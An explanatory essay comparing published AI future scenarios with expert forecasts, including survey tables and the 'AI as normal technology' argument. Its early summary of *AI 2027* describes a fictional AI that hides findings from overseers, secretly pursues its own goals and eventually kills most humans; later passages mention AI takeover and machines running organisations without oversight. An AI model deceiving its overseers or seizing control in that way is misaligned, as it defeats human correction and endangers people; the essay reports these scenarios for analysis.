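# Gradual, mixed and ordinary AI futures, and why few of them are written

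## Kinds of AI future and the claim that the undramatic ones are missing

People have written about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in novels, company manifestos, government planning papers and dated forecasts. The most widely read accounts tend to end with AI destroying or permanently subduing humanity, or with AI bringing an age of plenty. Either way, the change usually comes within a few years, after AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. Critics complain that this literature leaves out undramatic futures, meaning those that arrive gradually, have mixed outcomes or feel ordinary day to day. How far the complaint holds depends on which of these properties a critic means, since a future can easily have one without the others.

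### Two well-known accounts

The usual example of a dramatic future is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in every field) about three years later. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads a small group called the AI Futures Project.

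Recursive self-improvement drives the plot, with AI systems improving AI systems so that each gain helps produce the next. OpenBrain uses its models in its own research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. By late 2027, a model called Agent-4 makes AI research about 70 times faster. By then Agent-4 has developed goals of its own, and it hides some of its findings so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. The company's Oversight Committee has grounds for alarm, and the story splits at this point.

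In the "race" ending, the work continues. Agent-5, the successor, soon advises most senior officials in the US government. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests. For a while, people enjoy cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

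In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to stop and reassess. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build a replacement that reasons in readable English, so they can catch it scheming. The President shuts down rival American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but this one does what its overseers want. Poverty disappears, but inequality soars, a superintelligent system conducts surveillance, and a tiny circle of people controls the AIs. Around 2030 those AIs arrange a bloodless coup in China, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

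Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this second branch to show a "more hopeful" outcome, and reminded readers that they were forecasting, not recommending. Summaries leave out nearly all of that ambivalence, so some of the futures between the extremes are lost in retelling. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, gave the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The news site Semafor reduced the prediction to humanity not surviving.

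The best-known account of abundance is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In biology, for instance, Amodei guesses that foundational discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, could come at ten or more times the present rate.

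The essay describes more obstacles to rapid change than its reputation suggests. Amodei rejects both the idea that such AI would remake the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Cells grow at a fixed speed, some data does not exist yet, and clinical trials need people and permits. Each of these is a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them in time. The essay deliberately leaves out anything going badly wrong.

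### What a scenario claims

A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, with or without a probability attached. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that somebody can check later. Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to happen. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so its author can think each step likely and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

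*AI 2027* is meant to be both a forecast and a scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues give their goal as "predictive accuracy" but also call the story one of many possible futures. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "forecast scenario" and likened it to carefully researched science fiction. In November 2025 the team clarified that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later, as happens when a probability distribution has a long tail of later dates. The story therefore runs faster than their median expectation. They also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

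Counting scenarios is a poor way to find out what people expect, because some are not meant as predictions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test policies against and assigns no likelihood to any of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, recommends that the US and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give that plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

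There is a reasonable case for writing mostly about extreme futures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. It argues that AI planners should likewise choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, and adds that plans for hard cases often work in easier ones. That seems right if undramatic futures are milder versions of dramatic ones, but some of them pose different problems altogether.

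An AI system's capability is what it can do when tested, its diffusion is its spread into actual use across people, firms and public bodies, and its impact is what that use does to jobs, health, security or power. Two of the British Government Office for Science's scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show how similar capability can lead to quite different societies. In both, AI progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Slow Burn has limited adoption, a minimal economic gain and safeguards that contain most harms. Open Frontier has significant adoption, considerable job losses and many uncontained harms. A government that had prepared only for a runaway superintelligence might be poorly placed for Open Frontier.

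Sarma and colleagues use much the same three stages (capability, deployment and societal transformation). The gaps between these stages can be very long. In one survey they cite, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Pace, outcome and texture

Arguments about undramatic futures conflate three properties. Pace is whether change is sudden or gradual. Outcome is whether things end up good, bad or mixed, and for whom. Texture is whether the account is about exceptional events or daily life.

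Pace causes the most confusion, because people rarely specify which process they mean. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. Its web edition, *Advanced AI possible futures*, uses two sorting variables, one of which is "fast" against "gradual". "Gradual" there means that progress plateaus and gives way to narrower, specialised systems. But capability could also keep climbing while hospitals and tax offices take decades to absorb it. Many critics of the dramatic stories have that future in mind, and it has no obvious place in this scheme.

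A gradual path can also end terribly. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, starts with the dull subjects of workflow software, surveillance of office workers, and chatbots that stand between customers and anyone who could help. It extrapolates from these to AIs that run large organisations without human oversight and cut off people who do not comply. This scenario does not require superintelligence. The essay describes present annoyances better than it explains the step from bad customer service to machines that set their own goals, which needs more support. Researchers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small steps, have worked out a more careful version of the argument.

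The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the reverse case, very fast and thoroughly mixed. *AI 2040* also describes rapid change, even though superintelligence comes late. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Rodriguez and Cox say this slowdown would feel faster than any period in human history.

Someone could live through an AI takeoff, a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before, and remember a fairly normal decade. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman declares that the takeoff has already begun, yet he expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will vanish but that wonders will become routine, and writes that exponential growth "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Altman runs OpenAI and has an interest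 in making this sound comfortable, but his point about perception doesn't depend on his motives.

How ordinary a future seems also depends on whose point of view the story takes. *AI 2027* mostly follows executives, researchers and heads of state. In its race ending, someone without access to these people would notice lost jobs, new medicines, a generous income and many robots, but no catastrophe until the last day.

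### Dator's four futures

Futures studies encountered the habit of imagining either utopia or dystopia long before the present argument about AI. The futurist Jim Dator sorted images of the future into four archetypes, which *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) summarises while describing two graphic novellas about AI. They are growth, in which present expansion continues; collapse, in which society breaks down; discipline, in which scarcity is met with control; and transformation, in which values change fundamentally. The exercise is meant to unsettle assumptions and help people identify a future they would prefer, not to pick the correct one.

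AI futures fit the scheme fairly well. The British scenario Augmented Growth fits growth, with humans still involved in most tasks, many new jobs and an economic boom. *AI 2040* resembles discipline because governments ration computing power, although it has runaway abundance where Dator has scarcity. The race ending of *AI 2027* is collapse for the humans in it, and the slowdown ending looks like transformation. Unlike the two-way split, the four archetypes leave room for futures in which history carries on. They don't separate fast futures from slow ones, since a collapse can happen within hours or over a century.

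### What exists and what is missing

The table places eight published futures by how fast society changes and how people fare. Some placements are judgement calls, and *AI 2040* would fit in more than one row.

| Published future | Pace | Outcome for people |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Sudden | Bad: near-total extinction |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Sudden | Mixed: plenty, with power in very few hands |
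| *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei) | Fast: 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Good, by assumption |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman) | Fast, though it feels smooth | Good, with heavy job losses |
| *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project) | Late superintelligence, very fast economic change | Good materially, socially chaotic |
| Slow Burn (Government Office for Science) | Gradual | Mixed: small gains, few harms |
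| Open Frontier (Government Office for Science) | Gradual capability, wider disruption | Mixed, leaning bad |
| Automation drift (Communications of the ACM) | Gradual | Bad: subjugation by uncaring machines |

Descriptions of undramatic AI futures exist, but several groups say that something is missing, and they do not all mean the same thing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan use a two-by-two chart to make this complaint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that very few people had described any plausible path through superintelligence, and they planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of another "AI winter", including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash, but acknowledge that they do not develop a stagnation scenario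 in detail.

*60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list posted online, was meant to be complete but still leans towards dramatic futures. One of its eight groups covers futures with AGI in which humans survive and "things are somewhat normal". Only one of that group's 23 entries, "Slow take-off AI", is mainly about gradual development over decades or centuries. The others include a power grab by a small group that goes on to rule the world and an AI that keeps some humans as a zoo-keeper might, so "normal" seems to mean little more than that people are still recognisably human.

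A fairer complaint is that it is much harder to find a gradual, mixed future with a plot as long and a readership as large as those of *AI 2027*. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the US Vice President, while Slow Burn is one of five branches in a planning document for civil servants.

People who take middle outcomes seriously disagree about what they would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will transform society, but that people will adopt and govern over decades, much as they did electricity or the internet. Others expect disappointment, either because capabilities plateau or because AI spending and the value of AI companies fall sharply. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment accept that change will be slow but think humans will lose their influence anyway. More hopeful writers borrow the political scientist Charles Lindblom's phrase "muddling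 through" and expect institutions to cope by making small, successive corrections to what they already do. Some people think no middle outcome can last, because sufficiently capable AI will eventually push the world to one extreme or the other.

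## Forecasters' probabilities compared with the futures that get written

If undramatic AI futures are missing, forecasters should give them substantial probability while writers give them little attention. Both claims can be roughly checked, because several research groups have asked experts to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, and the best-known scenarios are few enough to sort by hand by how they end.

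The fullest recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

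### How big an effect by 2040

In the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, respondents gave probabilities for where AI's effect on society by 2040 would fall on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised it to rank technologies by impact. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so each level is meant to be ten times as powerful as the one below. The table combines Silver's definitions, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, with the average probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first row is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.

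| Level | Meaning | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | At most a leading invention of its decade | Credit cards, social media | about 30% | about 34% |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | A change in the course of human history | Agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | A new epoch for the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

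Forecasts have risen since the panel first answered this question in mid-2025. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's barely changed (7.18 to 7.25). Most of the movement seems to have been into level 8, which 53 percent of experts considered the most likely level, up from 38 percent. For the whole panel, including people who answered only once, Murphy and colleagues had reported a 32 percent chance of level 9 or above, and the 2026 figure is 35 percent.

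The race ending of *AI 2027* belongs at level 10, because Silver's example of a 10 is AI taking humanity's dominant position. Experts gave all of level 10, including any benign version, about one chance in nine by 2040. So they put most of their probability on worlds in which AI matters roughly as much as electricity did and humans are still in charge.

That is weaker evidence for gradual futures than it looks, because the scale ranks how much a technology matters but doesn't measure how fast it arrives or whom it helps. Electricity took decades to reach an 8. If AI reaches an 8 by 2040, less than twenty years after the release of ChatGPT, people living through it may not call the change gradual.

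The answers also depend on the 2040 cut-off. In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Somebody who thinks AI will remake the world in 2055 can therefore consistently choose level 8 for 2040. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, so the small number on level 10 may be too low.

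### What the panel was really answering

A different LEAP question has drawn more criticism. In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these estimates as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one.

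The chance that progress will be rapid can differ considerably from the chance that a panel will judge it rapid, as the blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of picking "rapid" if progress has been rapid and a 20 percent chance if it has not. The chance of the panel picking "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent. Predicting the panel's vote shares inflates the answer in much the same way. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure which version each respondent had in mind.

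The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, and a vote of the panel would let the researchers score forecasts anyway. That is a good reason to ask about the vote but a weak reason to leave out the plain question, and titotal proposed asking both. titotal also noticed, but did not name, two other questions in the first survey that asked about shares of the panel, so the Richter answers may have the same ambiguity.

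Correcting the error would probably strengthen the case that experts expect something in the middle. Doubts about the panel's judgement usually push small probabilities up, as in titotal's example, so the probability experts actually assign to rapid progress may be below 23 percent. This would not apply to experts who expect their colleagues to overlook rapid progress when it comes.

Another objection is that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the scenario in full. In it, AI can by 2030 handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and produce a three-minute song that sounds as good as a major-label release in a blind test. Robots load the dishwasher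 in some homes. The post calls this nearly AGI, or AGI outright, and complains that respondents had no way to choose stagnation.

One of the LEAP researchers replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Those panelists had a point about software. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which leading models, by February 2026, completed 12-hour programming tasks about half the time. Their claim is weaker for the dishwasher robots. A vote for "slow" is consistent with quite impressive AI, so we can't use it to count how many experts expect AI to disappoint.

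### Strong AI in a familiar economy

Economists have answered a similar question and then predicted what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, so the sample may be heavily self-selected. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to reduce this bias.

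The three scenarios for 2030 describe what AI can do, and the team reminded respondents that regulation or slow adoption could delay its use.

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and does half of the one-day freelance programming jobs.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It does nearly all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere humans can.
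- Rapid: AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, write a book of Pulitzer quality and negotiate the contract for it.

Economists gave slow progress 39 percent on average, the middle scenario 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress slightly more weight (45, 42 and 13 percent), and the public gave rapid progress 18 percent, the most of any group. Karger and colleagues also asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so titotal's criticism may apply here too.

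The growth forecasts don't depend on that wording. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, so these economists predicted a modest boost.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, with a range from 1 to 7 percent. AI experts expected 5.3 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the United States has not had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent since 1992–2001. The economists did expect large changes in employment and the distribution of wealth. In the rapid scenario, they expected labour force participation to fall from about 62 percent to 55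 percent by 2050, with AI accounting for about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs. They expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of the wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

In *AI 2040*, the economy doubles roughly every year. At 3.5 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 20 years, and even at 9.3 percent, the AI experts' high-end forecast for the rapid case, it takes nearly eight. Some respondents predicted much faster growth, but the researchers capped the values at 10 percent when they combined individual distributions, so the pooled figures provide little information about the most explosive possibilities.

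Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how capable AI would become. Most of the economists' expectation of ordinary growth therefore can't be explained by doubt that AI will become powerful. The reasons they gave included slow diffusion, ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Few well-known scenarios are set in the odd future that results, where machines outperform most professionals but the economy grows about as fast as the American economy did in the 1990s.

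### Good, bad and in between

Researchers have long asked whether people expect AI to go well. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) asked 170 people to assume that machines could one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 24 percent to extremely good, 28 to good on balance, 17 to more or less neutral, 13 to bad on balance and 18 to extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. The three middle outcomes together received 58 percent.

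The answers depended heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put 52 percent on the two extremes, compared with 28 percent among the most-cited AI authors. The conference-goers responded at more than twice the rate of the most-cited authors (65 against 29 percent) and made up the largest group, so the overall average overstates how polarised AI researchers were. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers were also fairly optimistic about AI's effect on humanity.

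Responses to LEAP's more recent questions suggest that many experts expect AI to have both good and bad effects. In the eighth wave, 57.5 percent predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About 73 percent thought it would make people better at solving problems, and 68 percent thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so many must have expected both.

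*Five Worlds of AI*, published in 2023 by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, provides the most useful categories for a comparison with published scenarios. They described five futures and declined to assign probabilities. In AI-Fizzle, the technology stalls and disappoints, as nuclear power did. In Futurama, it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but remains a tool. AI-Dystopia has the same technology with worse results, including mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite. Civilisation carries on recognisably in all three. In Singularia, superhuman AIs look after humanity like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe it out.

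On the forecasting site Metaculus, 230 users answered *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question about the world of 2050. They collectively gave Futurama 27 percent, AI-Dystopia 25, Singularia 20, Paperclipalypse 16.5 and AI-Fizzle 12. Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two worlds in which civilisation is no longer recognisable, together received about 36 percent. Another reading, with 245 forecasters, put Futurama at 31 percent. Both readings are undated and may well be older than the advances of 2026.

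Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is a play-money market that runs until 2150. Its users gave 38 percent to Singularia and 7 percent to Paperclipalypse, a total of 45 percent. These prices are weak evidence, because hardly anyone trades carefully on a question that resolves in more than a century, and no one could collect winnings if humanity went extinct.

### Sorting the well-known endings

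Sorting well-known scenarios by how they leave the world can show whether writers divide their attention the way forecasters divide their probabilities. An ending counts as catastrophe if humans are dead or have permanently lost control. It counts as abundance if very powerful AI has transformed material life, even if power is badly distributed. Otherwise, it counts as recognisable if people still run their institutions and AI is one important technology among others. If a work has two fully written endings, both count, whatever odds the author gives them.

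Five of the endings come from works already familiar: the two in *AI 2027*, and one each from *AI 2040*, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*. The other seven are from these works:

- Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which looks forward to people merging with their machines.
- The tale that opens Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), in which a secret team uses a superintelligence to take over an increasingly prosperous world.
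- Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which humans lose their grip on the future.
- Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a forerunner of *AI 2027* that the Centre for Future Generations used as one of the models for its own scenarios.
- *AI 2041* (2021), ten short stories by Chen Qiufan with commentary by Kai-Fu Lee.
- *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor.
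- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose title gives away the ending.

| Ending | Number | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 3 | *AI 2027* (race), *What Failure Looks Like*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Abundance | 6 | *AI 2027* (slowdown), *AI 2040*, *Machines of Loving Grace*, *The Gentle Singularity*, *The Singularity Is Near*, *Life 3.0* (opening tale) |
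| Recognisable | 3 | *What 2026 Looks Like*, *AI 2041*, *AI as Normal Technology* |

Nine of the twelve endings, or 75 percent, are catastrophe or abundance, while Metaculus forecasters give the matching worlds a probability of about 36 percent. The sample is so small that reclassifying one work moves the result by eight points. Whether a work is "well-known" is also a matter of reputation, since nobody publishes comparable readership figures. The weakest placements are probably the essays by Amodei and Altman. The people in them go on living in families and countries much like ours, so a different reader might classify both as Futurama. That would cut the share of extreme endings to seven in twelve, or 58 percent, which is still well above the Metaculus figure, though the sample is too small to be confident about the size of the difference.

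Sorting forecasts and stories into the same few categories also allows a fair comparison of the share of stories in a category with the share of probability forecasters give it. Comparing a single detailed story with a broad band such as level 8 would be unfair, because the band covers countless possible histories and the story is bound to be less probable.

The three recognisable endings are also unevenly covered. Metaculus users gave about a quarter of their probability to AI-Dystopia, in which things go badly without any machine takeover. Only *What 2026 Looks Like*, with its automated propaganda, comes near to that, and it stops before the consequences have played out. This small set of scenarios therefore lacks unpleasant middle outcomes more than pleasant ones.

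### Are these futures unwritten or just unread?

Government planners and think tanks do write about futures between the extremes. In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues at about its present rate in two, and accelerates sharply in one, called Take-Off. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In one of their endings, *A bright winter*, AI shares crash in 2027, investors cautiously return in 2028, and by 2029 people see AI as just another tool.

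When British officials and outside experts built the original version of their scenario set in 2023, they defined five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. They threw out the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. A set chosen for variety will include some quiet futures whether or not anyone thinks them likely, so one take-off in five is not a 20 percent forecast.

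The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for their usefulness to policymakers, which made calm futures less likely to be included. Its team started from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The team said it left out a world in which anyone can download powerful AI models and large-scale misuse does not follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The Centre's *The future of AI* then states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". That claim is reasonable if it means AI will change work and culture even without further progress. But a reader who doesn't know how the team picked its scenarios could easily mistake the scarcity of calm futures for a finding.

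Still, both organisations have published the kind of futures that critics say are missing. Few people outside policy circles have heard of them, while millions have read *AI 2027*, so the gap seems to be mostly in which futures circulate. Coverage of surveys is similarly selective. After the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers, the headlines were all variations on a 5 percent chance of human extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The researchers had also answered many other questions, including when machines would be able to do various jobs.

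None of this proves that readers or writers are making a mistake. Sarma and colleagues' case for planning around the most consequential futures also applies to writers. If each level on Silver's scale has ten times the impact of the one below, then level 10, to which the experts give an 11 percent chance, accounts for about four-fifths of AI's total expected impact, because 0.11 × 10¹⁰ is far more than 0.24 × 10⁹ or 0.35 × 10⁸. Impact on society has no unit, so this calculation holds only as far as the scale's metaphor does. But it shows why someone could think a level 8 future much more likely and still write about level 10.

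That argument is weaker for futures that are bad but not final, and forecasters most expect harms of this kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI will cause at least one event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Respondents thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. None of the twelve endings is mainly about a country carrying on after such an event.

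## The view that AI will transform society slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have made the best-known case for a gradual future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They consider this the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control.

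Narayanan has put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, although many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. The word does not mean predictable either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) pointed out that the rise of AI companions had surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation that many people expected had not happened.

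Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if models keep improving quickly. They therefore thought it was strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view.

### From invention to adaptation

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a laboratory advance to a changed society into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table is adapted from one in Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title.

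| Stage | Example from software | How people measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of whether users do better | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

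Methods are the easiest stage to measure, which according to the essay leads people to overrate what AI can do at work. In *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay posted on his blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman quotes its example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and gives much less weight to a lawyer's practical skills.

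A useful product also has to be reliable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that an AI agent's score of 70 percent could mean two things. If the agent always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. If it fails at any given task 30 percent of the time, someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two. When the team measured reliability separately, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years of model releases, while accuracy had risen sharply.

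Next, people have to learn to use the product and, in risky settings, show that it is safe. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years of approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely.

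Slow adoption also slows invention, because developers can learn some things only from real-world use. The game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after playing against itself for about three hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to put each version on real roads to gather data for the next.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity reached factories, owners first tried replacing the steam engine while keeping the belts and gears that carried its power around the building, but this did not work well. The large gains came after they rearranged the floor around the assembly line, with power available wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took about 40 years. Narayanan expects a similar process for AI, and thinks it has barely begun even in software, where programmers adopted AI agents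 early.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but diffusion also depends on how many people use it, how long they use it and what they use it for.

They describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological, since AI can only help or harm people once somebody uses it. But a reader could accept all four stages and still think AI will get through them in five years. The prediction that this will take decades also depends on the much more contentious claim that organisations and laws will change about as slowly as they did for earlier technologies.

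### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a process by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone. If the process used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

The parts of a process that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 60 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 2.2 times faster. Making that 60 percent instantaneous raises the figure only to 2.5, and better AI can't raise it further without speeding up some of the other 40 percent.

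Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. By the formula, doing them instantly would make the whole job 1.5 times faster.

Drug development is his main example of a bottleneck that computing in the laboratory cannot remove. He says that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, although that is closer to common estimates for the whole path from discovery to approval. A hypothetical drug might spend five years in the laboratory and seven in trials and review. Instant laboratory work would cut the total from 12 years to seven, making development about 1.7 times as fast. If trials and review also took half as long, it would be about 3.4 times as fast.

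This calculation covers the time needed for one drug. AI could also increase the number of good drugs that arrive each year by proposing more candidates or choosing ones less likely to fail in trials. Medicine could therefore improve by more than the formula implies, even if each trial took as long as ever.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much AI accelerates a research field. The model uses similar factors: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The acceleration can differ greatly between software design and cancer treatment.

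### Weak links in whole economies

Another economist, Charles Jones of Stanford University, applies the same reasoning to economic growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he observes that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

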